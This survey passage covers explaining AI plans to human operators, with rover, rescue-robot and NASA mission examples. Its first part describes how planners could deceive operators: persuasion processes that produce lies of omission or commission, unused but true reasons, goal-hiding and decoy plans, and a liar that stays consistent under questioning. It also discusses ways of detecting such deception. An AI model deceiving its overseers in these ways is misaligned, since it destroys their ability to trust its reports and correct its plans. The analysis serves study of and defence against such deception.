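A program that explains a plan usually has to leave things out. A designer can also use omissions or false statements to get a plan accepted. In *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?*, Chakraborti and Kambhampati show that model reconciliation needs only a small change to produce lies. They add that somebody has to program this deliberately, except for the omissions that come with any minimal explanation.

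### Four cases

As before, M_A is the agent's model, M̂ is the operator's model after the explanation, and π is the plan. The operator's remaining mistakes are the differences between M̂ and M_A.

| What the explanation does | Exact test | Rover example |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out an irrelevant truth | π is optimal in M̂ and stays optimal whichever remaining mistakes someone corrects | It explains a crater trip without correcting the operator's idea of what sampling costs |
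| Leaves a useful false belief in place | π is optimal in M̂, but correcting some of the remaining mistakes would change that | The operator wrongly thinks the direct track is closed, and nobody corrects this when the rover takes the ridge |
| Gives a true reason the planner did not use | Every statement agrees with M_A, but the planner's choice did not depend on it | It blames a blocked track, when the network was avoiding dark ground |
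| States a known falsehood | It adds a statement that is not in Γ(M_A), or removes one that is | It reports that an open track is closed |

An explanation of a good plan can depend on a false belief. In Chakraborti and Kambhampati's example, a robot inside a damaged building has to photograph a swimming pool and takes a long route. It reports rubble in two places, which is enough to make its route optimal in the supervisor's model. The supervisor later hears that a wall by the pool has collapsed and asks why the robot didn't come through the gap. The gap is blocked too, but the first explanation worked only because the supervisor didn't know the wall had collapsed.

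The same silence can make a bad plan look good without anyone saying anything false. If the operator's map wrongly shows the direct track as closed, a 9-unit trip over the ridge looks optimal, although a 7-unit trip is possible. The test in the table finds beliefs that make the plan look better, but it doesn't show whether a designer left them alone for that reason. Model reconciliation has no term for intention, whereas *A Formal Account of Dishonesty* (Sakama, Caminada and Herzig, 2014) uses a logic that represents intentions as well as beliefs and communication.

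Sreedharan and colleagues note that a true explanation could count as a form of lie if it presents a model the system never used, but they reserve the word for statements that the agent knows to be false. Reasons the system never used can still do harm. *How do I fool you?* (2019) reports a study in which explanations misled domain experts into trusting a problematic machine-learning model. An explanation can closely match such a model's outputs and still hide its biases.

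A deliberate falsehood is also different from an honest mistake. *Truthful AI* (2021) defines an honest system as one that avoids asserting anything it does not believe, and a truthful system as one that mostly avoids stating falsehoods. A planner's domain model can stand in for its beliefs. If M_A wrongly lists the track as closed, the planner's report that it is closed is honest but untrue.

### How model reconciliation can produce a lie

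Suppose the track between L and C is open and the operator knows it. The rover's supplier has set the planner to avoid that track to reduce wheel wear, but has not recorded this in the domain model. When the operator requests a crater photo, the planner routes the rover out and back over the ridge, which takes 9 units. The operator asks why the rover doesn't use the direct route, which takes 7.

Chakraborti and colleagues' 2017 definition yields no explanation here, because it allows only corrections that agree with the agent's model, and the two domain models are already the same. An honest answer would have to disclose the supplier's instruction.

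Without that restriction, the program can edit the operator's model freely, as long as C(π, M̂) = C\*(M̂). If it deletes the track between L and C in both directions, the ridge plan becomes optimal in that model, just as it did when the program reported a real rockfall. The test for a complete explanation gives the same result in both cases, because it compares costs only inside M̂.

Chakraborti and Kambhampati call the general version the persuasion process. Its only inputs are the human's model and the plan, ⟨M_H, π⟩. The definition no longer includes the agent's model or requires the plan to be optimal in it.

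They divide the resulting lies into two kinds, with names that are easy to misread. In a "lie of omission", the agent denies something that its model contains, for instance by claiming that a door does not exist. In a "lie of commission", it adds something that its model lacks, such as rubble in front of the door. The label can depend on how the modeller wrote the facts. The rover model lists open tracks, so falsely reporting that a track is closed deletes facts and counts as an omission. In a model that listed blocked tracks instead, the same report would be a commission.

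Lies can also introduce new objects or actions. Chakraborti and Kambhampati give the example of a robot that invents a Wumpus, a monster from a game that AI textbooks often use. They suggest taking more believable inventions from story-generating programs, and Sreedharan and colleagues mention large language models as another source.

Honest explanations should be easier to find than lies, because the agent's model limits the search. If the two models differ in ten statements, there are at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible sets of corrections. For lies, Chakraborti and Kambhampati give a bound based on the combined size of both models, which is 2²⁰⁰ if each has 100 statements. This larger search space is weak protection, because a liar needs only one lie that works. The rover model has six track facts, so a program that tries deleting up to two of them has at most 22 versions to test.

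### Whether people accept it

Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018), in *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, put three scenarios to 147 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, paying them $1 each. They published the study again in *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?* (2019). Participants imagined a team of two searching a building for victims after an earthquake. Forty-nine judged their own behaviour towards a human teammate, 50 judged a robot's behaviour towards a human, and 48 judged their own behaviour towards a robot.

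| Scenario | What one teammate does | Opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Belief shaping | Falsely reports an area as searched and clear, so that the other goes elsewhere | Two camps in all three groups |
| White lie | Explains a detour by one blocked door, when the real cause is rubble in several places | More favourable, with about 60% in favour when the listener was a robot |
| Blocking a path | Forces the other to take a costlier route and unlock a door that the first teammate needs | Mixed between humans, with about 60% in favour when the victim was a robot |

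For each scenario, participants rated on a five-point scale whether the behaviour was fine because it helped the team or made the explanation more effective. They then rated it again, assuming that a replay would probably reveal it to the teammate. This barely changed opinions on belief shaping, but the majority in favour of white lies disappeared unless the listener was a robot.

A seventh question was about an explanation that gave a true reason the planner had not used. Instead of listing the rubble, the explanation said that the left and right blocks were not connected in the upper part of the map. When one human gave this explanation to another, only 15% of respondents objected and more than half approved. Approval was about 10 percentage points higher when a robot gave the explanation, and about 20 points higher when a robot received it.

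Across all the scenarios, most people were either for or against misleading a teammate, with few in between, so an average would hide the split. ASU News' *When is it OK for AI to lie?* (2019) quotes Kambhampati's summary that participants were open to deception for the greater good, "especially for a robotic teammate". That remark refers to the group in which humans deceived a robot. Overall opinions about a robot deceiving a human were almost identical to those about a human deceiving another human, so the study provides no evidence that people find lying more acceptable from machines than from each other.

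The scenarios were hypothetical, and the benefit to the team was assumed. The question about blocking a path also covered whether it was fine to provide "untrue information", although nobody in that scenario does, so the answers are hard to interpret.

### The argument for white lies

A false explanation can be shorter than the true one, and in a rescue the time saved might save a life. But the listener keeps the false belief and goes on planning with it. A rescuer who thinks a door is blocked will not use it as an escape route, and an area falsely reported as clear may go unsearched if the other teammate is hurt.

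The argument also assumes that no honest message would work as well as a lie, which is not true of the white lie in the study. The statement that the two blocks had no connection was short, true and sufficient, and few participants objected to it. For a rover that really faces a rockfall, "the ridge is the shortest route still open" would work too. Chakraborti and Kambhampati's case for lying is stronger where every honest explanation is long, but a designer would have to show that the program had searched for a short one.

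The machine must also be able to predict the effects of its lie. Sreedharan and colleagues argue that its prediction can be wrong even if it has better sensors than its teammate and more time to calculate, because a sensor can fail, the situation can change, or the program may have overlooked something. They expect people to judge a machine much more harshly for a lie that went wrong than for an unintentional mistake.

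Chakraborti and Kambhampati also discuss consent, drawing on medicine. A Hippocratic text advises doctors to conceal most things from the patient, and doctors have long prescribed placebos. Support for such deception has since declined, and courts have been unsympathetic. In *Chester v Afshar* (2004), a surgeon lost the case for failing to mention a 1–2% risk of paralysis, and the patient did not have to prove that she would have refused the operation. A doctor's deception is also meant to restore the patient's independence, after which the relationship can end, whereas most people's dealings with machines have no such end point.

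*When is it permissible for artificial intelligence to lie?* discusses negotiation, where norms about an "invitation of trust" vary between cultures and people may expect some bluffing. Any exception for bluffing probably doesn't extend to explanations, because an operator who asks why the rover took the ridge is relying on the answer.

Finally, the benefit has to last over repeated use. Chakraborti and Kambhampati cite the philosopher Sissela Bok's idea of cumulative harm. Placebos work because patients trust doctors, and widespread use erodes that trust. They conclude that designers should either avoid such techniques or get consent to deception in advance, and should demonstrate gains over long-term use. However, a user who has consented to occasional lies has a reason to doubt every explanation.

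### Plans that hide their purpose

A planner can also mislead through the plan itself. Sreedharan and colleagues describe planning under controlled observability, in which the planner models what an observer can see and tracks which states the observer still considers possible. A k-ambiguous plan reaches its goal while at least k goals still seem possible to the observer.

Suppose an observer knows only whether the rover is at the lander or away from it. Driving to the ridge, taking a sample and driving back looks the same as driving to the crater, taking a photo and driving back, so either plan is 2-ambiguous. A planner can use the same search algorithm to make the goal clear, with a different test that requires few goals to remain possible. Hiding the goal and making it clear both require the same model of the observer.

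A single plan can inform one observer while leaving a second uncertain. In another of their examples, a truck has to deliver two of four packages. If it loads both from the same factory, a friendly observer who can identify the factory knows which two packages it will deliver, while an observer without that information still has six possible pairs.

An observer with a copy of the planning program could run it for each of the k possible goals and see which run reproduces the observations. To prevent this, the planner can pick one of the k goals at random, plan for it, and then find a plan for the true goal that produces the same observations. The observer's chance of identifying the true goal is then at most 1/k, provided the goals are independent.

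Deceptive path planning makes a decoy goal look more likely to an observer than the agent's true goal. If the observer can see the whole route, this works only until the agent is close enough to its true goal for that goal to look most likely. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (2026) studies repeated encounters with an observer that learns.

### What would expose a false explanation

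Readers cannot rely on noticing a false explanation. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), 589 people each rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements before and after feedback from an AI system. Deceptive explanations were more persuasive than either honest explanations or false labels without an explanation. A reflective style of thinking did not reliably protect people. Participants found logically invalid explanations less credible, but that would not help the rover's operator, because the lie is a valid argument from a false premise. The ridge route would be optimal if the track were closed. The experiment did not involve plans, and its result may not carry over to experts who know their site.

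A validator with its own copy of the domain model can help detect a false explanation if the operator checks the right plan. The ridge trip is valid whether or not the track is open, so checking it does not test the explanation. Checking the direct trip shows that it is valid in the operator's copy, which contradicts the explanation. But a true report of a rockfall this morning would contradict the copy in the same way, so the operator needs a new photograph of the track to tell whether the explanation is false or the copy is out of date. The validator also cannot detect an explanation that gives a true reason the planner never used.

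With access to the agent's model, a program can compare each statement in the explanation with Γ(M_A). This exposes the false report about the track without any planning. If the explanation instead omitted the track and relied on an old map, computing an optimal trip in M_A would reveal that 7 units are enough. Neither check would find the supplier's instruction, which is outside the domain model, or show which reasons the planner used. The supplier might also hand over a different model from the one the planner runs on. The operator could run the planner on the supplied file and compare the plans, but a planner that chooses between equally good plans, or returns suboptimal ones, can produce different plans even when the file is genuine.

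Repeated questioning is the only one of these checks that needs no model. *Truthful AI* proposes asking a truthful system follow-up questions to find out whether an earlier statement was misleading, which it calls truthfulness amplification. This suits selective explanations, since an operator could ask, "Is there anything I don't know that would make another route look better?" If the system lies, the operator has to look for contradictions instead. For example, the operator could ask for both the ridge sample and the crater photo with 10 units of charge. If the program proposes the original five-step plan, it contradicts itself, because the plan's last drive uses the track that was supposed to be closed. If it replies that 11 units are necessary, its answer is consistent with the false explanation, and a program that answers every question from the same false model will never contradict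 itself.

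## What user studies show about understanding and trust

The rover's operator might find a false explanation of the ridge route as convincing as a true one, so the operator's satisfaction is weak evidence that an explanation worked. User studies of plan explanations have measured several outcomes, and a good result on one doesn't guarantee a good result on another.

| Outcome | What the operator does | What a good result leaves open |
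|---|---|---|
| Judgement | Decides whether a plan is valid or optimal, or predicts the next step | Whether the operator's own decisions improve |
| Performance | Chooses goals or plans that turn out well | Whether the operator or the software did the reasoning |
| Perceived help | Rates the explanation | Whether it helped |
| Trust | Reports being willing to rely on the plan | Whether the plan deserved it |
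| Warranted trust | Relies on good plans and rejects bad ones | How the operator told them apart |

A study can measure warranted trust only if some of the plans it shows people are bad. Suppose an operator reviews 20 rover plans, ten of which would leave the rover stranded. An operator who approves all 20 or rejects all 20 judges ten correctly without distinguishing good plans from bad ones. Researchers can detect this by comparing how often people trust the good plans with how often they trust the bad ones. If the two rates are equal, people's trust is unrelated to whether a plan is good.

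### Judging a robot's route

In 2018, Chakraborti and colleagues tested model reconciliation in a mock search-and-rescue mission. A robot works inside a damaged building while its commander is outside with a map made before the disaster. The robot explains its route by correcting that map.

In the first of two experiments, 22 students played the robot's role. They annotated a teammate's outdated map to convince the teammate that each of 12 plans was correct and optimal. Twelve students could explain as much as they liked, and they mostly marked every difference between their map and the teammate's. The other ten were told to use as little information as possible, and they mostly produced minimally complete explanations. People can therefore arrive at both kinds of explanation on their own, although the map-annotation task steers them that way. Participants were more confident that the corrections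 were necessary than that they were sufficient. Some added notes, including comparisons of the plan's cost with that of alternatives.

The second experiment was a game for 27 people. Each player saw a map and the robot's route, could ask for an explanation, and then had to decide whether the route was optimal or only valid. Players gained 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one and lost 5 for an explanation. They also believed they would lose 400 points for accepting an impossible route, though no route in the game was impossible.

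Most players who asked for an explanation gave the right answer. Some received a plan patch, which corrects only the facts about the plan's own actions. On several maps, the patch did not prove that the route was optimal, but most players still gave the expected answer that the route was valid. This is good evidence that they were using the corrections rather than approving everything.

No group played the game without access to explanations, so the results can't show how much the explanations improved people's judgement. When the route was already optimal on their own map, players still asked for an explanation about a third of the time. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this partly to the scoring, which encouraged caution, and partly to the effort of working out the best route.

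Most players strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown. This was reasonable because the robot never proposed an impossible route and its corrections were true. But the game could not show whether the same players would have stopped trusting a robot with a faulty map.

Zakershahrak and colleagues measured mental workload in their study of explanations given in stages. People in a simulated rover mission filled in NASA's Task Load Index, a questionnaire about how demanding a task feels. Participants rated the staged explanations less demanding than the alternatives and preferred them.

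### From asking questions to making better choices

Krarup and colleagues collected questions that people ask about plans and found that most of them ask "why". These questions do not show what people gain from the answers. The statistical test treated the questions as independent, although many came from the same person, who may have had a favourite way of asking. The majority of "why" questions was so large that the finding would almost certainly survive a stricter test. Krarup and colleagues then ran a second user study with their finished tool for contrastive questions, and report that it demonstrated the tool's benefits.

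Eifler, Brandao and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies*, recruited 100 crowd workers for each of three planning domains. Everyone planned in rounds on a website, but only some could ask for explanations of conflicts between plan properties. Those who could ask found better trade-offs. This is stronger evidence than a rating because it compares the results the two groups achieved.

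Eifler and colleagues interpret the better trade-offs as a sign that people understood the task better. They may be right, but an operator who is told that taking the ridge sample rules out the crater photo can act on that without knowing why the two conflict. One way to test this would be to give both groups a new task in the same domain, without explanations. The group that had explanations earlier should keep its advantage if its members learned how charge limits the rover's trips, and lose it if they only followed the program's answers.

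### Conversation compared with templates

Fouilhé and colleagues tested whether people do better when they can ask about conflicts in their own words. Of their 131 participants, 66 used an interface based on a language model, and 65 chose from fixed questions and received answers built from templates. The same algorithms computed the conflicts for both groups. The study relied on the 2022 result and did not include a group without explanations.

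Participants had 15 minutes to plan a family's day from 19 possible activities, each worth one to three points. The activities were worth 37 points in total, but the conflicts limited the best achievable score to 27. Reaching that score meant giving up six activities, including a three-point drink with friends, so participants could not just keep the most valuable ones. The planner and the language model had no information about the points. Participants received £4.20 plus a bonus of up to £5 that depended on their score.

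| Measure | Language model | Templates |
|---|---|---|
| Average best score | 20.8 | 20.5 |
| People who reached 27 | 10 of 66 | 9 of 65 |
| Average time | 13.9 minutes | 14.0 minutes |
| Average number of questions | 11.4 | 22.8 |

The difference in scores was not statistically significant. Scores varied widely within each group, with standard deviations above 4, so the 95% confidence interval for the difference is roughly −1.2 to 1.8 points. This rules out a large advantage for conversation on this task, but not a modest one.

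People nevertheless rated the language-model interface significantly higher for helping them improve their plans and for making the task easier. If Fouilhé and colleagues had collected only ratings, this interface would have looked clearly better. The ratings still matter to designers, because people may avoid a tool they find unpleasant.

The language-model group asked half as many questions, but one question could trigger several formal queries. For example, "Can I add any other goals?" makes the program check every goal that the user has not yet required. On average, a participant's 11.4 questions triggered 41.7 queries. Half the conversations ended after a single question and answer.

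Within the language-model group, people who asked more questions tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.33. The template group showed no such relation. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that people who engage more with the conversation benefit more from it. Motivation could also explain this, since a motivated person may both ask more questions and work harder on the task. The correlation accounts for only about 11% of the variation in scores.

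The study also provides little information about whether the answers were accurate, because the researchers checked how the language model interpreted questions but not how it worded the results. Participants may have rated some wrong answers highly. They saw only the list of activities that each plan achieved, so the study tested how people choose goals, not how they read plans. The analysis also left out anyone who had never used the explanations, so it compared only people who were willing to ask for them.

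### Reviewing and editing an agent's plan

The planners in these studies had correct domain models, because the model defined the task. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied a less reliable planner. Its 248 participants used a simulated daily assistant that ran on the language model GPT-3.5-turbo. The assistant first wrote a plan in numbered English steps, then turned each main step into one action, such as a bank transfer or a booking.

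Participants fell into four groups. One group could edit the plan before execution, another could approve or correct each action during execution, a third could do both, and the fourth could do neither. Everyone worked on the same six tasks. The researchers rated the assistant's initial plans as flawed for three tasks and correct for the other three. The table gives the share of runs that ended with a correct result.

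| Task | Initial plan | No involvement | Execution only | Planning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Repay a credit card | Flawed | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Set alarms | Correct | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Book flights | Correct | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Plan a trip | Correct | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
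| Average | | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

Involving participants did not consistently improve the results. Editing helped with the currency exchange, where the assistant had put two transactions into one step but carried out only one action per step, so it always dropped one. Participants could fix this by splitting the step, but at most 13% of people in any group ended with the right result. A symbolic plan can't contain this mistake, because each of its steps is a single action by definition.

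Editing also made correct plans worse. On a five-point scale, their quality fell from 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8, and people who could edit the alarm plan got significantly worse results. People may take an invitation to edit as a sign that something needs changing.

Involvement during execution helped most on the trip task. The plan was correct, but the assistant often chose an itinerary that did not match the request. People who could step in got the right trip more often, though fewer than a quarter of them did. Approving actions one at a time is useful only if the person compares each one with the original request. Taking part in both planning and execution also increased people's workload.

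### Why flawed plans won trust

He and colleagues asked participants whether they trusted each plan to lead to a correct outcome. Their measure of calibrated trust counts an answer as right if the person trusts a plan with the top quality rating or distrusts one with a lower rating. Scores ranged from 0.75 to 0.97 on the correct plans but from 0.03 to 0.27 on the flawed ones.

A simple explanation for these figures is that people trusted nearly every plan, whether it was correct or flawed. The two groups that could not edit plans trusted, on average, about 87% of the correct plans and about 87% of the flawed ones. Their overall score was 0.50, the same as someone would get by trusting every plan when half are correct. People who could edit the plans also averaged 0.50, so looking more closely at the steps did not make them better at deciding which plans to trust.

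He and colleagues suggest that the flawed plans misled people because they looked plausible. A language model can write an orderly plan that mentions the right card number and the right date even when one step will fail. This explanation fits the results, but the experiment did not compare plausible flawed plans with implausible ones. Some flaws may have been hard to recognise. For instance, participants had to remember from a short tutorial that each step could produce only one action to see what was wrong with the currency plan.

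The measure also overstates some of the misplaced trust. The credit-card plan counted as flawed, but 78% of runs without user involvement ended correctly, so trusting it was fairly sensible. The trip plan counted as correct, though only 6% of such runs succeeded. The clearest case is the currency exchange plan, which never worked even though between 80% and 89% of the people who could not edit it trusted it.

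Participants who reported more experience with automatic assistants were slightly worse at judging whether the execution had succeeded, with a correlation of −0.20. Newer language models would probably make fewer mistakes on these tasks than GPT-3.5-turbo did. That would raise the calibrated-trust score of people who approve everything, but it would not make them better at noticing the remaining mistakes.

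### Plan review in spreadsheets

Plan review has since become a standard feature of programming agents. In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) tested a version for spreadsheets on 24 people, each of whom worked both with and without it. The agent, which used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, first asked about anything unclear in the request, then showed a plan of up to seven one-sentence steps. Users could edit the plan, run only part of it and check the spreadsheet before continuing.

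The finished spreadsheets were similar in both conditions. With the plan, people spent less effort refining the result, and they rated the tool higher for creativity and collaboration. Kumar and colleagues attribute the benefits mainly to the clarifying questions and the interface. They work at Microsoft, which has since released the feature in Excel.

As in the study of conversational explanations, people preferred one tool although their results were much the same with both. The plan's format also limited what a reviewer could catch. Kumar and colleagues told the agent to leave out low-level details so that the plan would be easy to read. A user could notice that a household budget included an irrelevant category for debt payments, but could not find a wrong formula because the plan left formulas out.

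### Which errors to plant

A study of warranted trust in symbolic plans would have to include faulty plans on purpose. There is little point in testing whether people can find a failed precondition, since a validator does that faster. The useful cases are plans that a validator accepts:

- The plan meets every stated goal but ignores an unstated wish, such as keeping some charge in reserve.
- The plan is valid but wasteful, and the explanation omits the better alternative.
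- The plan depends on a mistake in the domain model, such as too low a cost for driving over loose sand.

The third case requires participants who know something that the model lacks. The family-planning study had no such participants, because the researchers had invented the task and its rules, so anyone who disagreed with the planner about what was possible was mistaken. An experienced rover operator, however, may be right to expect a drive to use more charge than the model predicts. Fouilhé and colleagues leave open whether their results hold for experts, who they suspect would ask more complex questions.

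Half the initial plans in the daily-assistant study had flaws. An operator who sees one faulty plan in a hundred may check less carefully, so a laboratory study with many faults could overestimate the share of faults that operator would catch. A score that combines correct approvals and correct rejections would hide the missed faults, because someone who approved all hundred plans would be right 99% of the time but would still have approved the plan that strands the rover.

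## How space missions review and approve machine-made plans

Two NASA missions have used automated planners daily for Mars rovers, one with Spirit and Opportunity from 2004 and the other with Perseverance from 2021. The rovers' operators know things that the planner's model leaves out, and they can lose a rover if a plan is bad. Their choices of tools are good evidence of what people need before they will approve a plan, although the missions were not set up as experiments.

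### The daily cycle of Spirit and Opportunity

Radio signals take too long to reach Mars for anyone to steer a rover from Earth, so the operators of Spirit and Opportunity prepared a new plan for each Martian day, or sol. A sol is about 40 minutes longer than a day on Earth, and the communication schedule left 19.5 hours of it for work on the ground. Bresina, Jónsson and colleagues, in *Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN*, describe the cycle:

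1. The team analyses data from the previous sol to find out what state the rover is in and what surrounds it.
2. Scientists choose observations for the next sol. They deliberately request more than the rover can do, because they have only rough resource figures at this stage and don't want to waste any capacity.
3. A member of staff called the Tactical Activity Planner combines these requests with engineering tasks and builds a detailed plan. The plan has to obey the flight rules, which say how to operate the rover safely.
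4. The Tactical Activity Planner presents the plan at an approval meeting. Scientists and mission specialists criticise it and, with luck, accept it with only small changes.
5. The team turns the approved plan into low-level commands, validates them and sends them to the rover.

The plan had to be more than valid at the approval meeting, because the Tactical Activity Planner had to understand it, defend it to colleagues who might have wanted something else, and sign off on it, all under time pressure.

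### Why operators rarely used the automatic mode

The Tactical Activity Planner worked with MAPGEN, a program that divided planning between a person and an automated planner. Users could ask it to plan everything, add a few selected requests to the existing plan, or place a single activity near a chosen time. They could also drag activities along a timeline while the program moved others to keep the plan valid.

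The "plan everything" command produced plans that were close to optimal in the number of observations they included, but operators rarely used it. Bresina and colleagues give two reasons. The plans tended to lack an intuitive structure, so the Tactical Activity Planner could not explain them at the meeting. They were also often worse than they looked, because the model left out some of what people cared about. For instance, scientists could require three images of the atmosphere to be between 30 minutes and six hours apart, but could not say that they wanted them as far apart as possible. The model also did not cover how hard it would be to turn a plan into commands.

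Operators added a few requests at a time instead of planning everything at once. The result was much the same, but they could understand and adjust each intermediate plan, and they had a complete plan ready at almost any moment. MAPGEN helped by changing as little of the existing plan as possible at each step.

The closed-track rover example shows why this is easier to defend. The operator might first ask for the crater photo and return, which takes 9 units, and then add the ridge photo. That adds one step and one unit to the plan, and the operator can account for both. If the operator tries to add the ridge sample instead, the planner rejects the request, and the operator can easily see which request caused the problem.

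These observations come from MAPGEN's developers, who did not run a controlled comparison. The finding is more credible because they had little incentive to play down the success of their automatic mode. Their account does not show which of the two reasons mattered more, and the remedies differ. Better explanations could help an operator defend an unfamiliar plan, but would not add a missing preference to the model.

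Bresina and colleagues say their clearest lesson was the need for better explanations, especially of why the planner could not do something. MAPGEN could already show a minimal conflict among constraints. Operators found this useful when editing the scientists' constraints, but only developers used it during planning, when one conflict could involve hundreds of constraints. Many of these came from the planner's decisions about the order of activities or from the small parts that make up each activity. Grouping related constraints made the conflicts about ten times shorter, but this could still leave dozens of constraints to read. The developers also wanted MAPGEN to show users what they would have to give up to make room for a longer drive, which is the information a correction set provides.

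### Crosscheck and the activity that did not fit

Before the Perseverance rover landed in February 2021, its team built Crosscheck, a tool that explains the results of a scheduler called Copilot. *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien, 2020) describes the tool. Copilot places activities one at a time in order of priority and never moves them afterwards. This makes its core algorithm fast enough to also run on the rover's slow computer.

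For each scheduling step, Crosscheck shows which activities have been scheduled, which have yet to be tried and which have failed. It also shows the schedule's energy use and how its peak power changes over time. When an activity fails, Crosscheck first looks for the step at which it stopped fitting. It reruns the scheduler with the failed activity and only some of the higher-priority ones, halving the range of possible steps each time. This search works well because the room left for an activity mostly shrinks as the schedule fills up. With 64 activities, it takes about six reruns.

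Suppose the closed-track rover has to return to the lander, and its operator ranks the ridge sample first, the ridge photo second and the crater photo third. The crater photo doesn't fit in the plan. It would fit if it were the only request, but not once the plan includes the sample, so a search of this kind would identify the sample as the obstacle. The operator would then know that dropping the ridge photo won't make room for the crater photo.

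Crosscheck then works out which constraints are responsible. For each constraint on the activity, the scheduler computes when the activity could run without breaking it. If no time satisfies them all, Crosscheck tests the constraints one at a time, then in pairs, then in threes, and reports the smallest sets that no time satisfies. For example, an image may have to start before noon and also follow a drive that ends at 12:30. The operator can allow a later image or move the drive. In realistic plans, these sets never contained more than three constraints, so they are far easier to read than MAPGEN's conflicts.

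Energy shortages seldom have a single cause, so Crosscheck lists the activities that used energy before the chosen time, with the largest users first. In one example, heating for the drive motors and the arm is at the top. The list can mislead because it includes activities from before the battery was last full, whose energy use no longer matters.

Crosscheck's explanations describe what the scheduler did, not what is possible. Suppose a photo can be taken at any time, a weather reading can be taken only in the morning, and both need the same mast. If the photo has higher priority, the scheduler may put it in the morning and then fail to place the reading, although moving the photo to the afternoon would make room for both. Crosscheck would correctly report that the photo is in the way. Because it reruns the scheduler itself, Crosscheck finds reasons that actually affected the result, which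 is an advantage over the separate models that researchers build for learned policies.

The intended users tried Crosscheck in weekly sessions. Agrawal and colleagues report that in most cases users could tell what to change from the notes on a failed activity alone, though people without a background in scheduling found some of the terms unfamiliar. The paper gives no success rate and does not compare Crosscheck with working unaided.

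### Approving a range of behaviour

Until October 2023, Perseverance followed a master sequence that fixed the time of every activity, nap and heating period. Planners allowed generous margins because an activity that overran could disrupt the rest of the sol. On the earlier rover Curiosity, activities took 28% less time on average than predicted. When one finished early, the rover had to wait for the next start time, often awake and using energy.

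On 5 October 2023 the Mars 2020 mission began using an onboard planner. Operators now send a file that lists activities with their priorities, permitted start times, dependencies and resource limits, and the rover makes its own schedule. *In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines) explains that one part of the software builds the schedule, while another starts activities a little earlier or later as conditions change. The rover reschedules every hour while it is awake, and whenever something departs significantly from the plan. Reich and Chien (2025) report in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Trusted Autonomy on Mars* that it rescheduled about 16 times per sol on average, and up to 55 times.

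A reviewer who approves the new file accepts every schedule the planner might build from it, rather than a master sequence that shows what the rover is going to do. If a file contains ten optional activities, there are up to 1,024 combinations of activities that could run, before counting differences in order and timing.

Reviewers therefore have to concentrate on the limits. Suppose a camera must not point at the ground until the arm has moved out of the way, but nobody has written this down. In a fixed timeline, the omission may do no harm if the planner happened to put the arm movement first. A flexible file could pass the same review but produce the wrong order on Mars if the arm movement runs late. Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues (2025) found in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Mission Systems Engineering* that users knew what they wanted, but it was difficult to get them to state it at the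 start.

In the first release, activities could start early or late and take more or less time, but their order stayed the same. A second release, planned for spring 2024, let the planner change the order within the operators' constraints, extend drives and add optional activities when time and energy allowed.

### Testing the planner and the software that runs the plan

The engineers could not test every possible schedule, so they tested individual capabilities, such as heating, sleeping and dependencies between activities. For the first release, Parjan and Gaines report 32 groups of tests covering 154 requirements. The work uncovered 57 anomalies, which the team resolved by correcting the software or giving operators a rule to follow. Several of the critical ones involved heating, which depends on the time of day and whether the rover is asleep.

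One test shows how people can limit what the planner does after a failure. Activity C required A to succeed and B to finish. D required only that C had finished or was not in the schedule, and E depended on D in the same way. When an engineer made A fail, the planner correctly dropped C but kept D and E, so the failure did not remove every activity that followed.

Perseverance had been working on Mars for over a year, so engineers could also convert plans it had already carried out and see what the onboard planner would have done with them. A new mission would have no past plans to use this way.

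An earlier mission shows why testing has to include the execution of a plan. In 1999, NASA's Remote Agent experiment put a planner in control of a spacecraft as a technology demonstration, which lasted 48 hours according to Reich and Chien. A fault occurred in flight in the executive, the software that carries out the plan. Because the fault was not in the plan itself, neither a validator such as VAL nor a person reading the plan could have found it. Parjan and Gaines tested the planner together with the rest of the flight software, which is more likely to reveal faults of this kind.

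The mission introduced the planner gradually:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July and November 2022 | Staff rehearsed parts of the daily process with a replica rover on Earth |
| May to July 2023 | The planner controlled Perseverance in three trials, first for about 30 minutes with dummy activities and finally for a whole sol of real work |
| July 2023 | More than 150 staff took part in a course with over ten hours of material |
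| August 2023 | The team held a full rehearsal with the replica rover |
| 5 October 2023 | Regular use began |

*Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout* (Waldram, 2025) reports that a specialist in the new planner joined each planning shift for about six months after that. The mission also waited until operators were used to the first release before relaxing the restrictions.

### What operators inspect, and the results

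Before sending a file, operators can look at the schedule Copilot predicts and run the commands through a simulation based on the flight software. Afterwards, the rover returns a summary of its schedules. If a decision looks odd, an engineer can rerun the scheduling code on the ground from the same starting conditions and trace each step.

Some of the planner's decisions did look odd. Hazelrig and colleagues warn that experienced operators may expect it to save heating or time awake, and be surprised when it doesn't. They recommend teaching users that, about nine times out of ten, an activity will start at the earliest time they allow, even if this wastes energy. This simple rule makes the planner easier to predict, though not more efficient. MAPGEN's operators had the opposite problem, because its plans scored well but were hard to follow.

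*Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) reports that the onboard planner had carried out 384 plans over 656 sols by 25 September 2025. These included 17.4 km of driving and eight rock cores. Over more than 300 recent sols, 96% of the optional activities ran successfully, adding about 7.7% to the rover's planned activities, according to an analysis that Chien describes as informal.

The high success rate of optional activities also shows that ground predictions remain cautious. Hazelrig and colleagues explain that operators leave optional activities out of the power calculation, and that the rover often has enough energy for them even when the ground model predicts it won't. The approved forecast is therefore a poor predictor of how much the rover will do.

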